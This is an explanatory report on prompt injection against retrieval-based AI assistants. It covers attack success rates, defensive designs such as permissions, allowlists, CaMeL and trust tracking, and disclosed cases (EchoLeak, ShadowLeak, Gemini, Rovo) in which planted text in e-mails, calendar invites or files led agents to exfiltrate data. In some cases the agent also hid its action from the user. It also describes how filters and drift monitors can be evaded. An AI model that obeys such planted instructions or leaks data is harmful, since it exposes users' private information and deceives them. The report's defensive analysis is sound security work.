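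Anthropic's models were also tested against attackers who refine their texts. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and then the number of scenarios with at least one success. All results are for models that reason at length before acting.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
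| Operating a computer screen, 200 attempts | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser, 10 attempts | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The widely reported finding that no browser attacks succeeded therefore applies to Opus 5 with added safeguards, not to the model alone. Those safeguards were probes that check incoming text for planted instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A company that builds its own help desk on the model can't assume it has the same protection. In the coding test, the attacking program was trained against earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 might succeed more often.

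Other Claude models' resistance also varied widely between settings. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

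Developers also choose different tests, which makes their system cards hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only through connectors, the links to services such as e-mail, using attacks OpenAI already knew. The card reported a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. The help desk's developers could use such a score to spot a decline between two OpenAI models, but not to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

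Bruce Schneier goes further than the NCSC and says prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though he adds on Schneier on Security that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the evidence he cited concerns jailbreaks, and that a model built to process trusted and untrusted text separately might not have the weakness. None of these tests included such a design. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

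### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

A company can protect itself further by taking some decisions away from the model. If the model has no access to a document, a planted sentence cannot make it reveal that document. It also cannot make the model send data or issue refunds if separate software controls those actions.

The first way to limit the damage is to let each customer search only the passages she may read. These permissions, which also protect against extraction, restrict what a planted instruction can expose. The system should check them before it ranks passages. If the retriever picked the top five from the whole store and then removed other customers' e-mails, she might receive only one or two passages. The drawback is that she can't find a repair explained in somebody else's e-mail unless staff copy the advice into a public page without the personal details.

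Permissions protect less when an employee has broad access. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise her mailbox, and one message contains a planted instruction to look up salaries. She is allowed to read the salary file, so the retriever returns it. Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. Her company therefore also has to control what leaves the system.

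Software can check every outgoing request and every link in an answer against a list of approved sites. This would close the kind of route that EchoLeak used, and it would remove the link to the outside website in the help desk's planted e-mail. The check works however persuasive the e-mail is, because it only compares addresses. But the model could still name the website in words, and an approved site could pass data on to someone else. Customers would also lose useful links to sites that nobody had thought to approve, such as a new delivery company's tracking page.

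For actions that are hard to undo, the system can wait for a person's confirmation. The software should display the actual recipient and amount, not the model's description of them, because many successful attacks in the public competition also made the model hide its action from the user. But confirmation takes time and attention. If staff review 200 refund requests a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, they will see a fraudulent one about every five working days, and by then may be approving refunds out of habit.

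### Separating the reader from the planner

A more ambitious design prevents untrusted text from choosing the system's actions at all. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known example. One model writes a plan from the user's request, without access to the retrieved text. A second model reads the retrieved text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and passes values between the steps.

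Suppose a customer asks the help desk to send a returns label to the address in her last e-mail. The planner writes three steps: find the e-mail, extract the address and send the label. The reading model then processes the e-mail. If the e-mail contains a planted instruction to issue a refund, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no refund step and the reading model can't add one. An attacker could still influence the address, since the reading model supplies it.

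To protect such values, the software can record how far it trusts each one. A simple rule is

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n)),

so that a result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source. If staff-written pages have a trust of 2 and customers' e-mails have a trust of 1, an address copied from an e-mail has a trust of 1, even if the model combined it with information from a staff page. The company could require a trust of 2 for the destination of any parcel, and the software would then stop the shipment or ask someone to confirm it. Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control. Microsoft's FIDES applies it to agents, and PYMNTS describes its protection as deterministic, meaning that it follows from fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

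Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and two similar designs out of their experiments because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the planted text arrived after the system had fixed its plan. They add that these designs suit only a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness, though they do not measure by how much. The help desk could plan in advance how to find a return period or send a label, but not how to handle "please do what my landlord's attached letter asks", because the right steps depend on the letter. Letting the planner read the letter would expose the planner to any instructions it contains.

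### Why a false answer gets through

None of these limits would stop a planted e-mail that merely states the wrong return period. Suppose a trusted planner produces a plan to find the return period and report it to the customer. The reading model finds "90 days" in the planted e-mail, and the software passes this on. The attacker has changed the answer without changing any step in the plan. The customer is allowed to read the answer, it contains no link, and the system has taken no action that needs confirmation.

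Trust levels can help if the company requires answers about returns to have a trust level of 2. The software would then reject the 90-day figure because it came from a customer. This is equivalent to answering such questions from the policy pages alone, so it has the same gaps. For example, an old policy page that staff forgot to delete would still have the highest trust level.

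## Attacks on tested products in real use

After the help desk goes live, the company may learn of attacks in several ways. A security firm might show that an e-mail can make the assistant reveal an invented customer's address. Staff might find 50 messages in the archive that contain planted instructions. Or a real customer's address might reach a stranger, and staff might use the server logs to trace the leak to the assistant. These reports support different conclusions, though headlines tend to treat them alike.

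| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's demonstration on the live product | The attack can get past the defences in place | Whether anyone else has tried it |
| Attempts in the wild | Outsiders are trying the attack | Whether it works, and on how many people |
| Confirmed harm | At least one attack hurt a real user | How many other attacks nobody noticed |

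### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's e-mails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw that could make Copilot send private data to an outsider. Aim Labs named it EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of software flaws, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

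*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses public documents to describe what the attacker controlled. The attacker had no account at the victim's company and could not ask Copilot anything. They could only send an employee an e-mail with planted instructions and wait for Copilot to retrieve it. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the e-mail or follow a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought the e-mail into the prompt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Copilot retrieved the e-mail for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

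The attack could then extract anything else in Copilot's context, such as earlier chat messages and files it had fetched. Permissions did not prevent this, because Copilot read the files on behalf of an employee who was allowed to see them.

Ravia names four safeguards that Microsoft had in place.

| Safeguard | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|
| Classifier for planted instructions | Stop the e-mail before the model read it |
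| Link redaction | Remove links to outside sites from the answer |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser loading anything from unapproved sites |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents the answer drew on |

All four safeguards failed in the same attack. The first three could have stopped the e-mail from causing a leak, and the fourth, the source references, might have helped the employee trace a leak afterwards.

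If each of the first three safeguards independently stopped 90% of attacks, an attacker who started again after every failure would need about 1,000 tries on average to get past all three. An attacker who could work on one safeguard at a time and keep whatever worked would need about 30, or ten for each safeguard. Ravia's account resembles the second case. Early versions of the attack relied on the employee clicking a link or accepting an invitation, and the researchers kept improving it until it needed neither.

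The work still took skill and time. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, said his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned (Goldman, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025).

The repair took five months, which Gruss considered very long for such a flaw. He said Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and images from incoming content. They also mention reports of new options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

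Aim Labs gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page, says that companies could configure Copilot to ignore external e-mail. If that setting worked as described, it would have kept the planted message out of the prompt, but employees could no longer have asked Copilot about messages from customers or suppliers.

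Reddy and Gujral rate eight possible defences against each stage of the attack, but they ran no experiments, so the ratings are theoretical. For example, they expect a strict content security policy to stop the leak, but Copilot already had one. Whether a stricter policy would have worked depends on which sites it allowed.

Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. The only known attackers were researchers, so EchoLeak is a demonstration on a real product, although Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considered it less novel than Aim Labs did, describing it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

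### Gemini, ChatGPT and Rovo

Security firms also found the next three flaws. In each case, the instructions were in content the assistant read while doing an ordinary task.

| Product | Entry point | Failed or missing control | Supplier's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (2025) | An e-mail in a connected Gmail account | The agent did not refuse reliably, and nothing strictly limited the web addresses it could open | OpenAI fixed the flaw in about seven weeks |
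| Google Gemini (January 2026) | The description of a calendar invitation | Calendar privacy settings did not protect the user's private meetings | Google confirmed and mitigated the flaw |
| Atlassian Rovo (August 2026) | A file that the user uploaded | Nothing checked web addresses that the agent had put together itself | Atlassian opened a case but had not fixed the flaw when the discoverer published |

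ChatGPT's Deep Research agent rarely cited user-written web pages in the count described earlier. But when the agent is connected to a mailbox, anyone who knows the email address can add text to what it reads.

The security firm Radware found the flaw and named it ShadowLeak. In its report, *ShadowLeak*, Radware is unusually open about the attempts that failed. The agent refused a direct request to send personal data to an outside address, then several disguised ones. Later versions of the attack worked some of the time, and the last worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not state how many it ran. A red team that stopped after the first few versions would have concluded that the agent resisted this attack.

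Radware also found that ChatGPT restricted one way of leaking data by limiting the sites from which it would display images, but saw no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. The agent opened these addresses from OpenAI's servers, so the traffic never crossed the user's company network and the company's monitoring could not detect it.

Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who confirmed that the company had received the report. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, but it could not have observed attacks on other people's accounts. OpenAI's server logs would be better evidence of whether any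 occurred.

The Gemini attack leaked data by a different route, through a calendar event. Gemini reads the titles, descriptions, guests and times of calendar events to answer questions about a user's schedule. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security placed instructions in the description of an invitation. When the user asked about her schedule, Gemini answered normally that the time slot was free. It had also created a new event and written a summary of her private meetings in it, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). In many companies' calendars, the attacker could read that event.

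A filter on links or web requests would probably not have prevented this, because the data stayed inside the calendar service. Asking the user to confirm the event before Gemini created it might have, if the request had shown the event's full text. A developer therefore has to list every place where the assistant can write something that an outsider can read, including the less obvious ones.

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for products such as Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds shared documents. In a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, a user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo then sends tickets and documents to an outside website without asking for approval. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* adds that a support ticket or a connected service could also carry the instructions.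 That would make the attack easier because nobody would have to persuade the user to upload a file, but the demonstration used only an uploaded file.

PromptArmor's attack still worked when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but did not remove its tool for opening pages. An administrator could easily have assumed the setting blocked all outside traffic. Users may have had false confidence too. *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, an article on Atlassian's community forum, answers "No" and explains that files are filtered first.

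PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. It says Atlassian sent thanks and a case number, then did not answer several follow-up messages over more than two months. The evidence for this flaw is weaker than for those in Microsoft, Google and OpenAI products, which the companies confirmed, but PromptArmor did publish images of its server logs showing the stolen tickets.

In August 2026, another security firm, Varonis, disclosed a different flaw in Rovo, which it called RovoBlast. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* explains that the attack began when a user clicked a link that filled the chat box with the attacker's instructions. No retrieved document was involved. Rovo's research agent, which can browse the web, then sent company data outside the company. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

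The two attacks reached Rovo in different ways, but both relied on its ability to visit outside websites by itself. A fix that only stops links from filling in the chat box would not prevent instructions in a document from using that ability. The Hacker News (2026) therefore advises companies to tighten Rovo's permissions and limit which services it connects to, instead of relying on the web-search setting.

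Willison argues that any system is open to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". All four products had it. The help desk has to read customers' messages and needs some private data to answer them, but it has no reason to open a web address that the model has written, so the way to send data out would be the easiest of the three for its developers to remove.

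### Fifty promotional prompts

Microsoft (2026) provides a count of real attempts, though for a different kind of attack. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence what an assistant remembers. (The post's introduction gives the number as "over 50".)

Many of these links sat behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saved this instruction could favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

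The count suggests who might want to poison document stores, but it does not measure how often people do so, because the instructions came through a link, as in RovoBlast. Every case involved a real business, including health and finance sites and a security vendor. Free software lets a website's owner add such a button with little effort. In the earlier experiment with deep-research agents, Reddit comments led agents to recommend products that did not exist. A company that already plants text in people's assistants might well use forum comments to promote a real product in the same way.

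Microsoft counted 50 different prompts, but its post doesn't report how many e-mails contained them, how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. If one link reached 100,000 people, 1% of them clicked and half of those people's assistants saved the instruction, the link would alter 500 assistants' memories. It would alter none if the assistants already blocked such prompts, yet it would add one to Microsoft's count in both cases. The post also doesn't state how many links the researchers reviewed, so readers can't calculate what share was manipulative.

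Microsoft reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour in Copilot that people had reported earlier. This suggests that some defences improved after release, but Microsoft supplies Copilot and gives no success rates.

The post illustrates the possible harm with two invented scenarios. In one, a finance chief spends millions on a cloud supplier that a manipulated assistant recommended. In the other, a small business fails after investing its reserves in cryptocurrency. Microsoft does not document an actual loss.

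### Why a lack of known victims is weak evidence

The published accounts of EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the two Rovo flaws do not identify any victims. The Hacker News cautions that, for Rovo, the lack of identified victims in the two reports does not show that nobody used the attacks.

Victims would have had trouble noticing these attacks. Copilot's answer did not mention the attacker's e-mail. A user who reopened the Rovo chat saw ordinary suggestions for her tickets, and a Deep Research user saw no sign that the agent had contacted the attacker's server. Once a supplier knows what to look for, it can search its server logs for an attack, if it has kept the logs long enough. Microsoft may have done this before it said no customers were affected, but in the statement Goldman quotes, the company did not explain how it checked.

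All of these demonstrations stole data. None made a product give a false answer, such as a return period of 90 days, although experiments with PoisonedRAG and later attacks suggest that false answers are easy to cause. Researchers may demonstrate leaks instead because leaks are easier to prove. They can show the stolen text in a server log, and the supplier can recognise the leak as a security flaw. A false answer looks like an ordinary model error, and a customer would probably report it to the help desk instead of a security team. Confirmed harm from false answers may therefore be even harder to find than confirmed harm from leaks.

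### Why disclosed flaws do not give a failure rate

A buyer cannot estimate how often such products fail from five flaws in four products. That would require knowing how many teams attacked each product and how many attempts they made, including teams that found nothing and published nothing. A help-desk software supplier with five published flaws may have a more secure product than a rival with none, if the supplier pays researchers for their reports and the rival forbids them to test its product.

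Severity scores do not measure how often flaws are exploited. They mainly reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, so a flaw can be critical even if nobody is likely to use it. In October 2025, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) listed another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the same severity score as EchoLeak, 9.3. The entry also gives an estimated probability of about 0.5% that someone would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

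The October flaw also shows that a repair provides little information about the flaws that remain. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak by then, and the next year it published details of another flaw in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). All three flaws could disclose private information, but they may have had different causes, so the later two do not prove that the EchoLeak repair failed.

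When two teams search the same product independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of the total. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and m of these are the same, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If two teams each find ten flaws and five are the same, the estimated total is about 20. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the easy ones, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. PromptArmor and Varonis reported different ways into Rovo within the same summer, which is weak evidence that there were more to find, but one published attack from each is far too few to estimate how many.

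The discoverers' commercial interests affect which attacks they publicise and how they describe them. Aim Labs recommends its own guardrails on its page about EchoLeak, Radware invites readers of its report to try its product for protecting agents, and Microsoft includes search queries for its Defender security software in its post. These companies have a reason to publicise dramatic attacks and to describe them in strong terms, as Aim Labs does with "complete compromise". They have less reason to invent a flaw, because the supplier could deny it. Their accounts are therefore more reliable on whether an attack worked than on how dangerous it was.

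Suppliers rarely publish what they tested before release. Copilot's safeguards show that Microsoft had expected planted instructions and leaks through links, but not which attacks its testers tried or how often those attacks succeeded. System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative, but they mostly describe a model in standard test settings, while EchoLeak depended on how the Copilot software around the model handled e-mail, links and images. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Microsoft's testers never tried an attack like EchoLeak, tried one and gave up too early, or ran a suitable test that Copilot passed before a later change to the product opened the gap.

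## How later changes weaken a tested defence, and how operators watch for it

A product can pass a suitable test and become vulnerable later, even if nobody changes its defences. The help desk's developers chose their filter's threshold using the documents they had before release, and the filter keeps applying it even after the documents or the model that scores them changes.

### The same threshold with different documents

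The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmless documents follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of planted documents have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. If the filter blocks every document that scores t or more, then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t − μ₀) and miss rate = Φ(t − μ₁),

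where μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean scores of harmless and planted documents, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and 25% misses.

After release, customers start writing about a new router in unfamiliar terms, and the scores of harmless documents rise by 0.5, which raises false positives to 3.4%. If staff raise the threshold to 2.83 to bring false positives back to 1%, misses rise to 43%. The table compares this with two other changes of the same size.

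| What changes | False positives | Misses | Misses after staff reset false positives to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| Harmless documents score 0.5 higher | 3.4% | 25% | 43% |
| Planted documents score 0.5 lower | 1.0% | 43% | 43% |
| A new scoring model lowers every score by 0.5 | 0.2% | 43% | 25% |

Staff would probably notice the rise in false positives, because the filter would block more than three times as many genuine e-mails. They would not get this warning if attackers learned to write less suspicious texts. A new scoring model could even mislead them, because the filter would block fewer genuine e-mails while missing more planted ones. The AUROC is little help for detecting these changes, since it falls only from 0.98 to 0.96 if one group of scores moves and stays the same if both move together.

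Staff can find false positives in live traffic, but not misses. To measure misses, the company has to run known planted texts through the filter. If it rescored 300 of the red team's texts each month, a rise in the miss rate from 25% to 43% would mean 129 misses instead of 75, far more than chance would explain. Testers also need to write new texts, because the old ones would not reveal that real attackers had changed their style.

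### A new version of the language model

A new model version may respond differently to the same attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Anthropic models under the same two jailbreak methods, one that searches through many versions of a request and one that sends a single persuasive message. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful.

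| Model | Both methods, per attempt | Persuasive message only |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 3.00% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.42% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 7.63% |

Moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which sounds like a minor update, tripled the overall attack success rate and multiplied the persuasive message's success rate by about 18.

*JailMeter* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Across 11 jailbreak methods and 12 models from the Llama and GPT series, attacks were generally less successful on newer models. Both results can be true, because models can improve on average while a particular update makes one worse. Old attacks may also still work after an update. *REPRO* (2026), which describes a program that writes jailbreaks, reports that attacks found on xAI's Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little adaptation, though the researchers did not measure how often.

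All three studies concern jailbreaks. There is less evidence about planted text, and it is mixed. In the Gray Swan results described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more resistant than GPT-5.5, while Opus 5 was clearly more resistant than Opus 4.8.

Switching to another supplier's model may make a larger difference. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that instructions planted in synthetic documents succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Four kinds of instruction worked on Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked much more often. A company would need to know which kind before relying on the average.

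### Why replaying old attacks is not enough

Replaying the attacks from the original test, the obvious check after an update, can give a misleading result. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The researchers started with a fixed attack on each task and then allowed revisions, up to 64 attempts in all.

| Agent's model | Tasks where the fixed attack succeeded | Tasks where any attempt succeeded |
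|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

A company that switched from Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.5 would see the success rate of the fixed attacks fall by three quarters, while that of the adaptive attacks more than doubled. Replaying old attacks is still a quick way to find a large weakening of the defence, but a good result is not enough to approve an update.

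The risk also depends on whether the attacker wants to change the agent's answer, as with the false return period, or something in the application. With GPT-5.5, adaptive attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks when they only had to change the answer, compared with 29% when they had to change something in the application.

Testers must also use the same judge and the same number of attempts for both versions. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks written in less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when a program looked for keywords in the reply, but 2.7% when a language model judged it. If an update changes how a model words its refusals, the success rate measured by keywords could change even though the model's safety has not.

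### New sources, new tools and a growing store

Suppose the company lets the assistant search a customer forum and gives it a tool that opens parcel-tracking pages. The red team tested neither. The forum lets more people add text to the store, and the tool adds a way to send data out. The old success rate no longer describes the system, and the company can't use it to estimate the new one because results for the same model differ so much between settings.

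How much the store grows may matter less than what the company adds to it. PoisonedRAG still worked in a far larger store, but it succeeded much less often once researchers had added correct passages on the same questions. Removing correct passages should have the opposite effect, so staff who delete duplicate pages could make an old attack work again. These experiments compared stores that researchers had built for the purpose, rather than following one company's store over several years.

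### Asking the same questions every night

The simplest form of monitoring uses check questions with known answers. The help desk could run it in four steps.

1. Staff choose 200 questions and record the correct answer, the page that contains it and the person responsible for that page.
2. Every night, a program asks the questions and saves the five retrieved passages and the answer.
3. A second program compares both with the record.
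4. Staff receive an alert if the total falls below a limit or if the assistant gets any question about money wrong.

Suppose the assistant normally answers 190 of the 200 correctly. If errors are independent, the total will usually vary between 184 and 196 by chance, so a score of 187 is little evidence of a change, but 180 probably reflects a real one. The saved passages help locate the cause. If the right page has dropped out of the top five, the fault is in the store or the retriever. If the page is still there, staff should check the other four passages and the language model.

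The record can become outdated. When the company changes its returns policy, someone has to update the expected answer too, or the program will report the new, correct answer as an error.

Check questions also miss attacks on questions outside the set. If customers ask 5,000 different questions and an attacker targets one at random, there is only a 4% chance that it is among the 200 check questions. Real attackers will probably target questions that are worth money to them, so the company can improve its chances of detecting an attack by including those.

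### Comparing score distributions

A company can also compare this month's filter scores with those from before release. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the statistic

D = max over x of |F₀(x) − Fₜ(x)|,

where F₀(x) is the share of the old scores at or below x and Fₜ(x) is the same share for the new ones. With n scores from each period, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) by chance only 5% of the time. For 1,000 scores from each, that limit is 0.061. In the threshold example, the rise of 0.5 in the harmless scores gives a D of about 0.20, so the test would detect it easily. A company that ran the test every day would need a stricter limit, since a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm about every 20 days.

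The test is much worse at finding planted documents. Adding 100 of them to a store of 100,000 can change D by at most about 0.001, whatever their scores. The company would be more likely to find them if it compared scores separately for each source, because 20 planted messages among 400 from one forum could change that forum's D by up to 0.05.

### Testing whether the supplier changed the model

Check questions may not reveal a small change to a rented model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a more sensitive test. They send the model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Because these numbers vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers repeat the request and average the results. Their statistic is

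S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|, summed over the n tokens seen,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. To find out whether S is unusually large, a program mixes the two sets of replies, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives an S at least as large.

This test had an AUROC of 0.915 for telling 290 altered versions of five open models from the originals. A test that used 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the first test's clearest advantage is its lower cost. Running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

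The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which suppliers offer particular models, for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No supplier confirmed a change. Two of those the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. The suspected changes are therefore unexplained shifts in output, and new hardware or software may have caused some of them.

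*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from the text of its replies, without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. The researchers search for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, because even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie.

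To find such prompts, they send many short prompts three times each, at the setting that should make the model choose its most likely token. They keep five that produced different replies and sample each 50 times as a reference. At each later check, they sample each of the five three times. Three replies to a tied prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so checking only one prompt would raise many false alarms. This would happen by chance for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

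On nine open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The supplier Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. In a separate survey of 131 inexpensive endpoints, 22% had no usable prompt.

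*You've Changed* (2025) describes a third approach, which applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to longer samples of generated text and can also detect changes caused by subtle prompt injection. An alarm from any of these tests shows only that the model's output has changed, so the company still has to rerun its attacks to find out whether the model has become less safe.

### Reading a sample of answers

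Staff could also read 200 randomly chosen answers each week and compare them with current policy. If 1% of all answers are wrong, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is 2%. A random sample is therefore more likely to reveal a general decline than an attack on one question. To look for attacks, staff could read a second sample drawn mainly from answers about money and answers that rely on newly added documents.

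Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that human review is hard to expand as a system gains users. They also warn that monitoring can invade users' privacy, which matters for a help desk whose reviewers would read customers' messages. Their NIST report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and divides monitoring into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

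The report documents problems and does not set requirements. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, uncertainty about what to measure and no clear plan for responding to an anomaly. They also struggled to monitor new features as fast as suppliers released them. A company can use the six categories to look for gaps in its monitoring, but not to show that its monitoring is adequate.

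### When an attack looks like drift

Suppose the help desk gives a 90-day return period slightly more often each month. Staff may have extended the period for some products, or an attacker may be sending a few e-mails a month. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) explains that adversarial drift depends on the classifier in use, because attackers adapt to what it blocks. Most drift detectors are designed on the assumption that drift is independent of the classifier, which lets attackers manipulate them. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) says that planted data can imitate a real new pattern, and so misdirect a system's updates or stop it from adapting to a real change. Both papers study classifiers that learn from a stream of data, but a help-desk filter that updates itself would have the same weakness.

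A slow attack can go undetected if the alarm compares each month's scores only with the previous month's. If scores rise by 0.05 a month, D between consecutive months is about 0.02, well under the limit of 0.061 for 1,000 scores. After ten months, D between the current and pre-release scores is 0.20. The company should therefore keep the pre-release sample and compare each month's scores with it as well.

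Automatic updating can make a filter treat planted text as normal. Suppose the filter in the threshold example resets its threshold every month to block the highest-scoring 1% of new documents.

| Planted share of new documents | New threshold | Planted documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.33 | 25% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 37% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 55% |
| 5% | 3.85 | 80% |

If 5% of new documents are planted, a filter that blocks 1% of new documents can catch at most a fifth of the planted ones. The number of blocked documents stays normal, so staff get no warning from it. A safer rule is to reset the threshold using only documents that staff have checked.

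Several comparisons can help staff tell an attack from drift.

| What staff check | More typical of drift | More typical of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the new documents | Staff, or many unrelated customers | A few accounts, or several opened at the same time |
| Which answers changed | Many questions on the same subject | One valuable question, always with the same false answer |
| Where the new scores fall | Across the usual range | Just below the filter's threshold |
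| Whether the facts changed | The person responsible for the policy confirms it | That person knows of no change |

The last check is the most useful, because an outsider who can send e-mails can't alter what the policy's owner knows. The other checks can mislead. Honest forum users may copy one another's mistake, and a patient attacker can write from many accounts. Staff can also remove the new documents from a copy of the store and ask the question again. That shows whether those documents caused the change, but not whether somebody intended it. While staff investigate, the company can keep the documents out of the live store, which does little harm if they are customers' e-mails.

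### When to test again

A company that retested everything after each new e-mail would never finish, so it needs a written list of changes that require new tests.

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new language model, or an alarm from a change test | Check questions and old attacks at once, then adaptive attacks |
| A new embedding model or filter | Retrieval, false positives and misses |
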